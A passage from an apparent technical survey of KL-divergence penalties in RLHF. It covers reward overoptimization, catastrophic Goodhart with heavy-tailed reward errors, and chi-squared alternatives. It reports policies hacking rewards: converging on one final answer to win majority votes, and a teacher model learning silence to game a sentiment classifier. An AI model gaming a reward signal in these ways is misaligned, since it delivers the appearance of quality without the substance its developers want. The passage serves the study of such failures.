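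Even when the reward model's errors are well behaved, a policy may have to stay very close to the reference policy for the inequality to give a useful limit. Suppose a reward model is exact except on one kind of output, which it overrates by 5 points, and the reference policy produces that kind once in 10,000 times. With the best choice of t, the inequality limits the average error to about 0.11 points for a policy 0.1 nats from the reference. At 2 nats, slightly more than best-of-16 sampling uses, the limit is 1.4 points, and a policy can reach it by producing the overrated kind 28% of the time. Beyond 9.2 nats, the inequality can't exclude even the largest possible average error, 5 points, because a policy that produces only overrated outputs is 9.2 nats from the reference.

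The inequality describes the worst case. In reinforcement learning, much of the divergence comes from changes that have little to do with reward, so a policy 20 nats away may not have found the flaw, but the inequality can't rule out that it has.

### Penalized training as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues justify the penalty differently. They read the formula for the optimal penalized policy, π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, as Bayes' rule. The reference policy π₀ is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence the reward provides about each output, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

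For the summarizer that writes B 20% of the time, the prior odds of B to A are 1 to 4. B scores one point more, so at β = 1 the score difference multiplies those odds by e, or about 2.7. The posterior odds are about 2.7 to 4, which is the 40% probability of B given earlier. Halving β squares the factor. The penalty weight therefore sets how strongly a difference in score should count as evidence.

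This reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the problem of reaching it. If developers want a chatbot that never swears, the target can be the reference policy with every text containing a swear word removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. They could train a model toward that target, or sample from the reference policy and discard any text that contains a swear word. Training can fail because the target is wrong or because the algorithm doesn't reach it. The equivalence is still in use. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating reinforcement learning for agents, includes a proof of it for whole sequences of an agent's states.

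However, the Bayesian update weights each output by exp(reward/β), so it amplifies errors in the reward just as it amplifies real differences in quality. If the reward model overrates an output by one point, that output gets 2.7 times the weight it should have at β = 1, relative to a correctly scored output. At β = 0.25 the factor is 55, and at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the gold reward lost by optimizing a proxy instead, and the proxy's error enters it through the same exponential. They conclude that weaker penalties make reward hacking worse. The loss does not have to grow exponentially, though, because it can't exceed the gap in gold reward between the best and worst possible outputs.

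The Bayesian argument explains how a penalty preserves the character of a language model, but not why it would protect against a faulty reward. Korbak and colleagues say they took the reward model as given. They also acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β and does not explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL divergence during training.

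### Gao and colleagues' penalty experiment

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by using PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, varying the penalty weight from run to run. They plotted proxy and gold reward against the KL divergence from the initial policy.

At a given divergence, a policy had about the same gold reward whatever the weight of the KL penalty. The weight changed how far the policy diverged. Under stronger penalties, the divergence leveled off during training, and so did the gold reward. Gao and colleagues therefore compare the penalty's effect on gold reward to early stopping, since a developer could have obtained the same gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping at the same divergence.

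At a given divergence, penalized policies had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but no more gold reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider. In an invented example, an unpenalized policy might reach a proxy reward of 1.5 and a gold reward of 1.0 at 20 nats, while a penalized policy reached 1.7 and 1.0. The extra 0.2 of proxy reward comes with no increase in gold reward, so a developer who looked only at the proxy would wrongly prefer the penalized policy. Because of this wider gap, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

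The penalized objective favors a higher proxy reward per nat of KL divergence. It discourages changes that add divergence without raising the proxy reward, such as a new greeting. This doesn't explain why none of the extra proxy reward carried over to gold reward.

PPO complicates the comparison because it already restrains each update, which slows the policy's drift. All the runs had this built-in restraint, so none shows what happens without any. Gao and colleagues write that they do not know why PPO's restraint appears to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

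Gao and colleagues also warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. They tested one policy size and one reward model size, and a gold model scored the outputs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) claims more broadly that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL threshold. It cites Gao and colleagues for this, so it adds an interpretation rather than a second experiment.

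If the penalty does act like early stopping, developers cannot use the proxy reward to choose the right penalty weight, just as they cannot use it to decide when to stop training.

### Weak and strong penalties in a newer experiment

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues found a pattern that seems more favorable to the penalty. They measured how far gold reward fell from its smoothed peak to the end of training, in standard deviations of gold reward on the starting policies' outputs.

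| Penalty weight β | Runs | Fall in gold reward from its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Exploratory | 0.067 |
| 0.005 | 12, over four pairs of policy and proxy | 0.00 to 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | At most 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 1 | At most 0.007 |

The fall was about ten times larger under the weakest penalty than under the two strongest. However, these were mostly single runs, and the 0.067 fall is within the range seen across the main runs at β = 0.005. The smoothed measure also shows an average fall of about 0.02 when there is no real decline. It is plausible that a weaker penalty leads to a larger fall, and the three main runs with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy had an intermediate average fall of 0.03, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

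The comparison doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues either, because early stopping would also reduce the fall from the peak by ending training before gold reward dropped further. A penalty strong enough to keep the policy at its starting point would prevent the fall entirely, but it would also prevent any gain. To show that the penalty does more than early stopping, an experiment would have to find higher gold reward at the same KL divergence, or a higher peak.

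The main runs also show how loosely a penalty weight controls divergence. With β = 0.005 in every run, the Qwen policies ended an average of 112 or 119 nats from their starting points, depending on the proxy, and the Llama policies 179 or 261 nats. The weight sets how much reward is subtracted per nat but doesn't limit how far the policy can diverge. In these runs, the gains in proxy reward outweighed the penalty, which was 0.56 standard deviations of proxy reward at 112 nats and 1.3 at 261 nats.

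### What early stopping may not provide

Two policies with the same average divergence and the same gold reward can still differ in ways that matter. One difference is how much more likely any single output can become. In the formula for the optimal penalized policy, an output's probability changes by the factor exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Since Z is the reference policy's average of exp(r(y)/β), it is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest possible score. If r_max is the highest, no output's probability can rise by more than a factor of

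exp((r_max − r_min)/β)

With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the limit is a factor of 7.4. It applies to each prompt separately, whereas a stopping rule usually depends on the average over prompts. In the earlier example, a policy always gives a harmful answer on one prompt in a thousand, where the reference policy gave it 1% of the time. A rule based on the average would not detect this. The optimal policy at β = 0.5 could give that answer at most 7.4% of the time, even if the reward model gave it the highest possible score.

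This protection disappears quickly as β falls. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy can raise an output's probability by a factor of up to about 22,000, which is enough to make an output that appears once in 10,000 samples the usual one. At β = 0.005, the limit is e²⁰⁰, which is no limit in practice. If the reward is unbounded, there is no such limit at any β. The limit also applies to the optimal policy, which real training only approximates.

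The penalty also preserves variety. The best penalized policy can still produce every output that the reference policy could. If two summaries have equal scores and the reference policy wrote one three times as often as the other, the best penalized policy does too. Without the penalty, the objective favors collapse onto the top-scoring output. Stopping early only interrupts that collapse, and some variety may already be lost.

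Korbak and colleagues cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarization, storytelling, dialogue and code generation when researchers maximized reward alone. They argue that variety matters even when a user wants one good answer, because the spread of a model's outputs indicates how certain it is, and because methods that draw on many outputs often find a better answer than the most probable one. They also point to a method that moves a model toward a target distribution without reinforcement learning and performs about as well as training with a KL penalty. In their view, this shows that the KL penalty, rather than reward maximization, accounts for the success of such training.

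Finally, a penalty may make training steadier. An early-stopped policy is still changing when training ends, so stopping a little later can give a different result. Under a penalty, each further increase in an output's probability adds more penalty than the last, and training can settle where the added penalty balances the gain in reward. The leveling-off in Gao and colleagues' strongly penalized runs fits this account. But an experiment on mathematical reasoning shows that a small penalty does not guarantee steadiness.

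### Spending divergence on a few tokens

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn mathematics without an answer key. One common method samples several solutions to a problem, takes the most frequent final answer, and rewards every solution that reaches it. The researchers trained three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 problems, sampling eight solutions per problem and using a KL penalty with β = 0.005.

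With this majority-vote reward, accuracy improved at first and then dropped sharply. The policies began to give the same final answer to different problems, which guarantees agreement whether or not the answer is right. In longer runs accuracy fell close to zero while the overall KL divergence stayed low. When the researchers measured the divergence separately by token type, it rose steeply on the final-answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens before them.

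They explain this by how GRPO, the algorithm they used, adds up the penalty. It penalizes divergence at each token, so rewriting the reasoning would add penalties at hundreds of positions, while changing the answer adds them at only a few. Since the reward depends only on the answer, the model can raise it with the least penalty by leaving the reasoning alone and changing the answer.

A rough calculation shows how little the KL penalty discourages a policy from settling on a favorite answer. Suppose the answer is one token, and the policy raises its probability from 1% to 100%. That adds log 100, or about 4.6 nats, of divergence, which gives a penalty of 0.023 at β = 0.005. The reward for agreeing with the majority is 1. For the penalty to outweigh that reward, β would have to exceed about 0.2, some forty times its actual value, and a penalty that strong would also restrain useful changes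 to the reasoning. Over a 500-token solution, the change adds less than 0.01 nats per token on average, so it barely shows on a chart of average divergence.

Ye and colleagues prevented the collapse by blocking training updates on the answer tokens, so that the reward could change only the reasoning and the formatting. Training also stayed stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual reward signal. With half the signal, accuracy declined gradually, and with three quarters it collapsed quickly. The method also removes the KL penalty on the answer tokens, so a stronger penalty there can't explain the improvement.

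The majority vote is a proxy that shifts as the policy's answers change, and this feedback helped cause the collapse. The experiment also used only one penalty weight. But changing a few tokens incurs only a small KL penalty wherever the reward comes from. If a reward model responds strongly to an opening phrase, or a judge's score depends mainly on the final verdict, the policy could likewise raise its reward by changing a few tokens.

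The same study tested a method that rewards a model for confidence in its own output. Again with β = 0.005, the overall divergence rose sharply and the model collapsed into confident repetition. A small penalty can therefore fail to limit a large change across a whole output as well as a change to a few tokens.

### Current practice

Preference training still usually includes some form of KL penalty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe KL-regularized reinforcement learning as one of the two most common ways to align language models, alongside best-of-n sampling. DPO includes the penalty weight in its loss. The main reason for the penalty is still that the reward is an imperfect stand-in. Lambert writes in the September 2026 version of his textbook that the reward signal in RLHF is at best a proxy and therefore requires regularization. Developers also want to keep the fluency and general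 abilities that the model had before preference training.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet argue that safeguards such as the KL penalty can suppress valuable improvements along with harmful changes, and distract from the question of what to optimize. They cite work from 2025 arguing that KL regularization can exclude policies that perform well but lie far from the reference policy. They left the penalty out of their own preference-training experiments. The average gold reward peaked at about 27 nats with PPO and 39 nats with GRPO, and the proxy reward was not a reliable guide to further progress. They located these peaks with a separate reward model not used in training.

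Developers often drop the KL penalty when a program can check the answer. Wang, Liu and Blanchet cite two large projects from 2025. Hu and colleagues improved reasoning using ordinary PPO with rule-based rewards and no KL regularization, and Yu and colleagues removed the KL term from their training method. An exact check stays accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point, so the main reason for keeping the policy close no longer applies. Learning to reason at length may also require a large departure from the original model. Dropping the penalty also saves computation, because the developer no longer has to run the reference policy on every sampled output.

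The argument that a KL penalty helps preserve variety still applies when answers can be checked. A reward for correct answers gives no credit for finding several different solutions, and in some of the experiments described earlier, trained models solved fewer problems than their originals when both had many attempts. An exact check of the final answer also doesn't cover the rest of the output, including whether the reasoning is sound or readable. A penalty discourages the policy from losing those qualities if the reference policy has them, although the effect may be weak at the small weights now in use.

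## When a KL penalty fails to protect

A KL penalty can fail to protect true reward in at least two ways. First, the reward model may make errors so extreme that a policy can exploit them while barely moving from the reference policy, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Second, the reference policy may be a poor guide to acceptable behavior, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024). In theory, both problems are reduced by a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster than a KL penalty when a policy favors outputs that are rare under the reference policy. In experiments so far, the clearest advantage of a chi-squared penalty is that it still works when developers set the penalty weight too low.

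### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They assume that, on the reference policy's outputs, the true reward is light-tailed, meaning its extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. The error is heavy-tailed, which makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed too.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of an output's proxy reward exceeding t is t⁻² for any t above 1. One output in a million then exceeds 1,000, and those that do average 2,000. If a policy moves 1% of its probability to these outputs and leaves everything else in proportion, its average proxy reward rises by about 20. The divergence is only 0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻⁶) − 0.01, or 0.08 nats. Moving less probability further out is cheaper still:

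| Threshold t | Share of reference outputs above t | Probability moved above t | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in a million | 1% | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | One in a trillion | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000,000 | One in a trillion | 0.01% | 200 | 0.0017 |

With a high enough threshold, a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward at any divergence above zero, so the KL-penalized objective has no maximum, however large β is. If proxy reward were normally distributed, a divergence of K could raise its average by at most σ√(2K), the limit from the discussion of preference data. For a divergence of 0.08 nats, that is 0.4 standard deviations.

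A KL penalty can fail when the tail of the reward distribution under the reference policy decays more slowly than exponentially. Moving probability c/t above a reward threshold t raises the average reward by roughly c or more and adds about (c/t) × log(1/P(t)) nats of KL divergence, where P(t) is the share of reference outputs with reward above t. When P(t) is t⁻², the logarithm grows far more slowly than t, so the added divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases. When P(t) is e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm equals t, so the added divergence stays near c at any threshold. For a normal distribution, it rises with the threshold.

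Because true reward is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence approaches zero cannot change its average true reward by much. The policies in the table can therefore earn enormous proxy rewards with almost no change in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although here the term means that optimization achieves nothing, not that it does harm.

The result also applies to language models, because the reward depends only on the finished text and any distribution over finished texts can be produced by some choice of next-token probabilities. Policies like those in the table therefore exist for language models.

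Training may not find such policies, even though they exist. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that it samples, and it would practically never sample a one-in-a-trillion output unless earlier updates had made that output more likely. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and divergence would more likely both grow, in which case true reward might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed target. Once a policy trained this way sometimes exploits errors in the proxy reward, making those errors more extreme can raise proxy reward with less added divergence than improving ordinary answers.

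Best-of-n sampling can't make these moves without a large n, because it never raises an output's probability by more than a factor of n. In the example, moving 1% of the probability to rewards above 1,000 would take at least 10,000 samples per prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the proxy gain from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n, though that gain may still include very little true reward.

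### What selection does to true reward

Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler kind of optimization, which keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a cutoff. They assume the proxy's error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true reward does. As the cutoff rises, average true reward approaches its value under the reference policy, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error.

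Suppose true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error has the t⁻² tail from the earlier example. The average true reward is then 0.66 for outputs in the top 8% by proxy reward, 0.21 for the top 1%, and 0.02 for the top 0.01%. Average true reward therefore rises under light selection but falls back almost to 0 under heavy selection.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded, then weakening the KL penalty toward zero raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit. This holds even though the proxy reward is inaccurate for individual outputs.

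Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the error averages zero at every level of true reward, but its standard deviation is 2 for outputs within one point of the average true reward and zero for all others. About one output in 800 then scores above 6 because of a lucky error, while only one in a billion has a true reward that high. Almost all the top scorers are therefore mediocre, and raising the cutoff further can never bring their average true reward above 1. That average approaches 1, not zero as the paper states, because higher cutoffs increasingly favor the best of the outputs with noisy scores. The example still shows that light tails and unbiased errors are not enough without independence.

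The heaviness of the error's tail doesn't by itself determine how dangerous a proxy is, because dependence between the error and the true reward can reverse the effect of heavier tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case in which large errors tend to accompany low true reward. In that case, strong selection drives true reward toward zero, and true reward falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

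### Whether reward models are heavy-tailed

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, which had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and those scores looked roughly normally distributed. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are much less like a real reference policy's outputs than chat responses are.

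Sampling can miss rare errors, so the researchers also ran an automated search for inputs with unusually high scores. The search found little worth exploiting, though a stronger one might have found more. A policy that produced the best input 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, and because that input was improbable, the policy would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model.

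These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, since heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed. They are weaker evidence about flaws too rare to appear among 16,000 responses, and training could still make such flaws common.

Zhang and colleagues later similarly described widely used open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were built for. For some tests, they had to make rewards heavy-tailed artificially. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is dependence between error and true reward, although OpenAI's unreleased reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

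A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If scores lie between 0 and 1, moving 1% of probability can raise the average by at most 0.01. Every reward model with a limited input length technically has a highest score, but the theorem still describes the model well if that score is extremely high. Developers can also impose a bound. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) transforms the reward to keep it within fixed limits and reports more stable PPO training.

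Bounding the reward can introduce errors. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with a bounded reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A bound also leaves ordinary errors in place, so a classifier that scores a wrong answer 0.99 still rewards the policy for producing it.

### Staying close to an imitation of people

The argument by Cohen and colleagues applies even to bounded rewards, because it concerns the reference policy. Developers want the optimized policy to behave in ways people would find acceptable, but the KL penalty measures its distance from a model trained to imitate people. That training reduces KL(people‖model), which is very large if the model treats something people do as impossible, but rises only slightly if the model gives some probability to things they never do. The penalty then limits KL(policy‖model), but limiting these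 two divergences does not limit KL(policy‖people).

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with coins. Suppose a trusted person always shows tails, and an imitator gives heads a probability of 0.5% because it has seen a limited number of examples. The divergence from the person to the imitator is 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the imitator is zero nats from it but infinitely far from the person, because it sometimes shows heads and the person never does. A policy that shows heads 5% of the time is still only 0.07 nats from the imitator, and one that always shows heads is 5.3 nats away.

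The full argument has four premises:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out many actions that people would never take.
2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them common.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple to describe, for example as "do whatever maximizes this number".
4. An imitator that prefers simple explanations will be especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior.

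Cohen and colleagues turn these premises into a theorem about an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction. This imitator considers every computer program that might predict people's actions and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that predicts people well, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, then predicts reward-seeking actions. Both programs fit the data equally well until the event, so no amount of earlier data changes their relative weights. If the second program is 20 bits longer, the imitator must give the reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, when the event occurs.

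A policy can then follow that behavior from then on with a total KL divergence of at most 20 bits, or 14 nats. A realistic addition would be longer. An addition of 300 bits would bring the divergence to 208 nats, which is within the range that ordinary training runs reached in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*.

More training data barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest unprecedented event still to come takes longer to describe, but the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem holds no matter how safely the people in the data behaved.

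No one can build this ideal imitator, and real language models may rule out strange behavior more readily than it does, or less. The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists within the KL limit. The theorem's practical importance depends on the premise that near-maximal reward is harmful, which Cohen and colleagues take from other work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on incomplete proxies.

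### The silent teacher

To test whether real models behave this way, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in conversations of 256 tokens. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, served as the reference policy and also played the student. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The researchers built the policy so that its total KL divergence over a conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats, instead of subtracting a penalty.

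With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, and the classifier scored each one a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher could not guarantee silence, but it used almost the whole budget to make silence more likely.

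Most of the policy's divergence from the reference policy came in the first few turns. Once a transcript contained several empty turns, the reference policy assigned high probability to more of them, so further empty turns added almost no divergence. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without changing the total KL budget, the share of empty turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats. The average divergence per token fell even though the behavior was no closer to normal. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers monitor total divergence rather than the per-token average.

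GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimized teacher:

| Comparison | Preferred the less optimized teacher |
|---|---|
| Reference policy against 10 nats | 84.7% |
| Reference policy against 20 nats | 88.7% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% |

These limits are fairly tight for reinforcement learning, so the experiment is good evidence that a policy's behavior can change a lot while its total divergence stays small. The evidence that the policy moved away from human behavior is more indirect. A limit of 10 nats lets a policy make a behavior certain if the reference policy shows it once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, but they didn't measure this. The experiment also doesn't support the premise that high-reward policies are simple because they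 maximize reward. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded by this particular classifier.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible predictor of people gives it. If one plausible predictor in the coin example gives heads zero probability, the imitator does too. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If one of the plausible predictors describes the trusted people correctly, any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the people. No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model, so the proposal remains untested.

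### A penalty that grows faster for rare outputs

Where KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

If a policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives once in 22,000 times, the KL divergence is 10 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 22,000. In the heavy-tailed example, gaining 20 points by moving 1% of probability to rewards above 1,000 gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100. Gaining 20 points from rewards above 1,000,000 also gives about 100, so, unlike with KL, moving less probability further out does not reduce the divergence.

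A short calculation shows what this achieves. The gain in average reward is the reference policy's average of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1) × (r(y) − mean reward). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most

gain ≤ σ√χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of reward under the reference policy. If the tail were t⁻³ instead of t⁻², the reward would still be heavy-tailed but σ would be 0.87, and a chi-squared divergence of 0.08 would limit the gain to 0.25. With exactly t⁻² the variance is infinite and the inequality gives no protection.

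Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a limiting case at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. For tails heavier than exponential but lighter than any power of t, they prove that the proxy gain stays finite at a fixed divergence for every order above 1. Their bound on the gain does not shrink to zero with the divergence, so it rules out unlimited gains but does not show that small policy changes are harmless.

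The best policy under a chi-squared penalty weights outputs in proportion to how far their reward exceeds a cutoff and drops those below it, whereas under a KL penalty the weight grows exponentially with reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two penalties. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the combination lowers the limit on how far an output's probability can rise from a factor of about 22,000 to roughly 1 + 1/β, or 11.

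In an example adapted from theirs, half of the reference policy's answers are adequate, with a true reward of 0.5. One in 2,000 is excellent and worth 1. The rest are worth 0, including a bad answer that is as rare as the excellent one. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons might contain neither rare answer, so a reward model could easily confuse the two and score the bad one at 1. At β = 0.05, the best KL-penalized policy gives the bad answer 96% of the time. The policy with the combined penalty gives it 0.5% of the time and an adequate answer 99%.

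A stronger KL penalty would also work in this example. At β = 0.15, the KL-penalized policy gives the bad answer less than 3% of the time. Huang and colleagues construct a harder case to show that in general no KL weight performs as well.

### What has been proved about true reward

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, builds the combined KL and chi-squared penalty into DPO by replacing log(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀) in the loss. They prove that, with n comparisons, the trained policy's true reward falls short of any other policy's by at most an amount that shrinks like √(C/n), where C is 1 plus the other policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. With enough comparisons, χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose outputs the data cover. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the largest C among all the policies the model can represent.

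The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that true rewards are bounded, and that the model can represent the ideal policy. The guarantee weakens exponentially as the range of true rewards grows, and the best β depends on quantities that developers do not know.

*Correlated Proxies* gives a guarantee based on the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's behavior. Measuring both gains in standard deviations, it proves that

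true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)) / ρ

The guarantee of a true gain disappears quickly as optimization increases. Suppose the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward is 0.8 and proxy scores are normally distributed. Best-of-16 sampling raises the proxy by 1.77 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 7.3, which guarantees a true gain of at least 0.19 standard deviations. Best-of-64 raises the proxy by about 2.4, but its chi-squared divergence is 31, and the bound no longer rules out a loss. True reward may well keep rising at that point, but the correlation alone doesn't guarantee it.

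Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation and train the policy to do well under it. This gives a tighter bound on the true gain:

true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

The two bounds reach zero at exactly the same point, however, so the improvement doesn't extend the range of optimization that is provably safe.

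### Tests of chi-squared penalties

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO by using each to train a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a baseline.

| Penalty weight β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
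| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings of β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the margin of error. χPO did much better than DPO when the penalty was too weak or training went on too long, although its own win rate also fell after four passes at β = 0.05. The same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO, so its policies stayed closer to the reference, even as measured by KL divergence. The experiment therefore shows that χPO tolerates poor settings better, but not that its best result beats well-tuned DPO.

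*Correlated Proxies* compared KL and chi-squared penalties in reinforcement learning, using the best weight for each. In its language model test, a larger reward model supplied the gold reward. The reference policy scored 16.37. Training lowered the score to 9.16 without a penalty, but raised it to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. Scores varied by 0.27 across the KL runs, so it is uncertain whether chi-squared is better than KL, but either penalty is clearly better than none.

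In the other tests, agents acted over many steps, and it mattered more which distribution the penalty compared. In a simulation of insulin treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step could eventually push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the agent's choice of actions did not improve on the reference policy. Penalizing changes in both the situations the agent encountered and the actions it took cut the losses by about a third, and KL and chi-squared gave almost the same result. Penalizing action choices alone is equivalent to penalizing situations and actions together for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but the two can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

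Later studies extend these results but don't settle the comparison for language models. Liu and colleagues improved on the method from *Correlated Proxies* in five simulated environments when they evaluated policies under the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on proxy scores raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power with their signs preserved, which makes the tails heavier without changing the ranking of outputs. Higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold reward closer together than KL did. But a higher-order divergence is never smaller than a lower-order one, and the penalty weight was the same throughout, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

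This kind of caution can also waste a good reward model. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose among sampled answers with a rule that shifts between exponential and chi-squared-style weighting for each prompt. They normalize scores to between 0 and 1 and call a prompt heavy-tailed when many answers score near the top, which is a different property from the unbounded extremes in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. The rule is more cautious when high scores are common than when they are rare. It outperformed fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference evaluations across a range of models.

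None of this has displaced the KL penalty. Lambert writes that many alternative regularizers are used in one research project and then dropped from the next model in the same line of work.

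## Classifiers and verifiers under sampling and search

Some learned rewards are classifiers, such as a verifier that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one passes the classifier, but not the chance that a passing sample is good. If the highest-scoring outputs are mostly bad ones that the classifier overrates, drawing more samples eventually makes the chosen output worse.

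### How a classifier differs from a preference model

A preference model's scores have no fixed scale, while a classifier's usually lie between 0 and 1. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes verifiers in general as models that map a question and a chain of reasoning to a number in this range. A fixed scale lets a developer set a threshold and return nothing if no output reaches it, whereas a preference model only ranks the candidates, even if all of them are bad.

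A bounded score also saturates. A typical classifier computes a raw score s and converts it to a probability with 1/(1 + exp(−s)), so a raw score of 5 becomes 0.993 and a raw score of 10 becomes 0.99995. In reinforcement learning, a policy rewarded with the probability gains almost nothing by raising the raw score from 5 to 10, whereas a policy rewarded with the raw score would gain five points. Saturation doesn't help under best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores and so still prefers a wrong solution at 0.99995 to a correct one at 0.993.

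Developers usually train a classifier to separate typical good outputs from typical bad ones, but selecting outputs with it favors its false positives, the bad outputs it accepts.

### When good outputs are rare

Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs are good, and a classifier passes 90% of the good outputs and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, 900 good ones and 990 bad ones pass, so 47.6% of the passing outputs are good. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs, 98.9% of the passing outputs would be good. A pass from the same classifier is therefore much weaker evidence that an output is good on hard prompts, where good outputs are rare.

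Suppose a developer draws n outputs and returns a random one that passes, or any output if none pass. The third column of the table shows how often the returned output is good.

| Samples n | Chance that at least one passes | Returned output is good | Returned output is good, with a rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 1% | 1% |
| 16 | 26% | 13% | 13% |
| 100 | 85% | 41% | 40% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 48% | 43% |
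| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 48% | 18% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 48% | Under 0.1% |

At first, more samples help because they make it more likely that at least one output passes. After a few hundred samples, some output almost always passes, so further sampling changes very little. With a perfect checker, 100 samples would yield a good output 63% of the time, and 1,000 samples almost always would.

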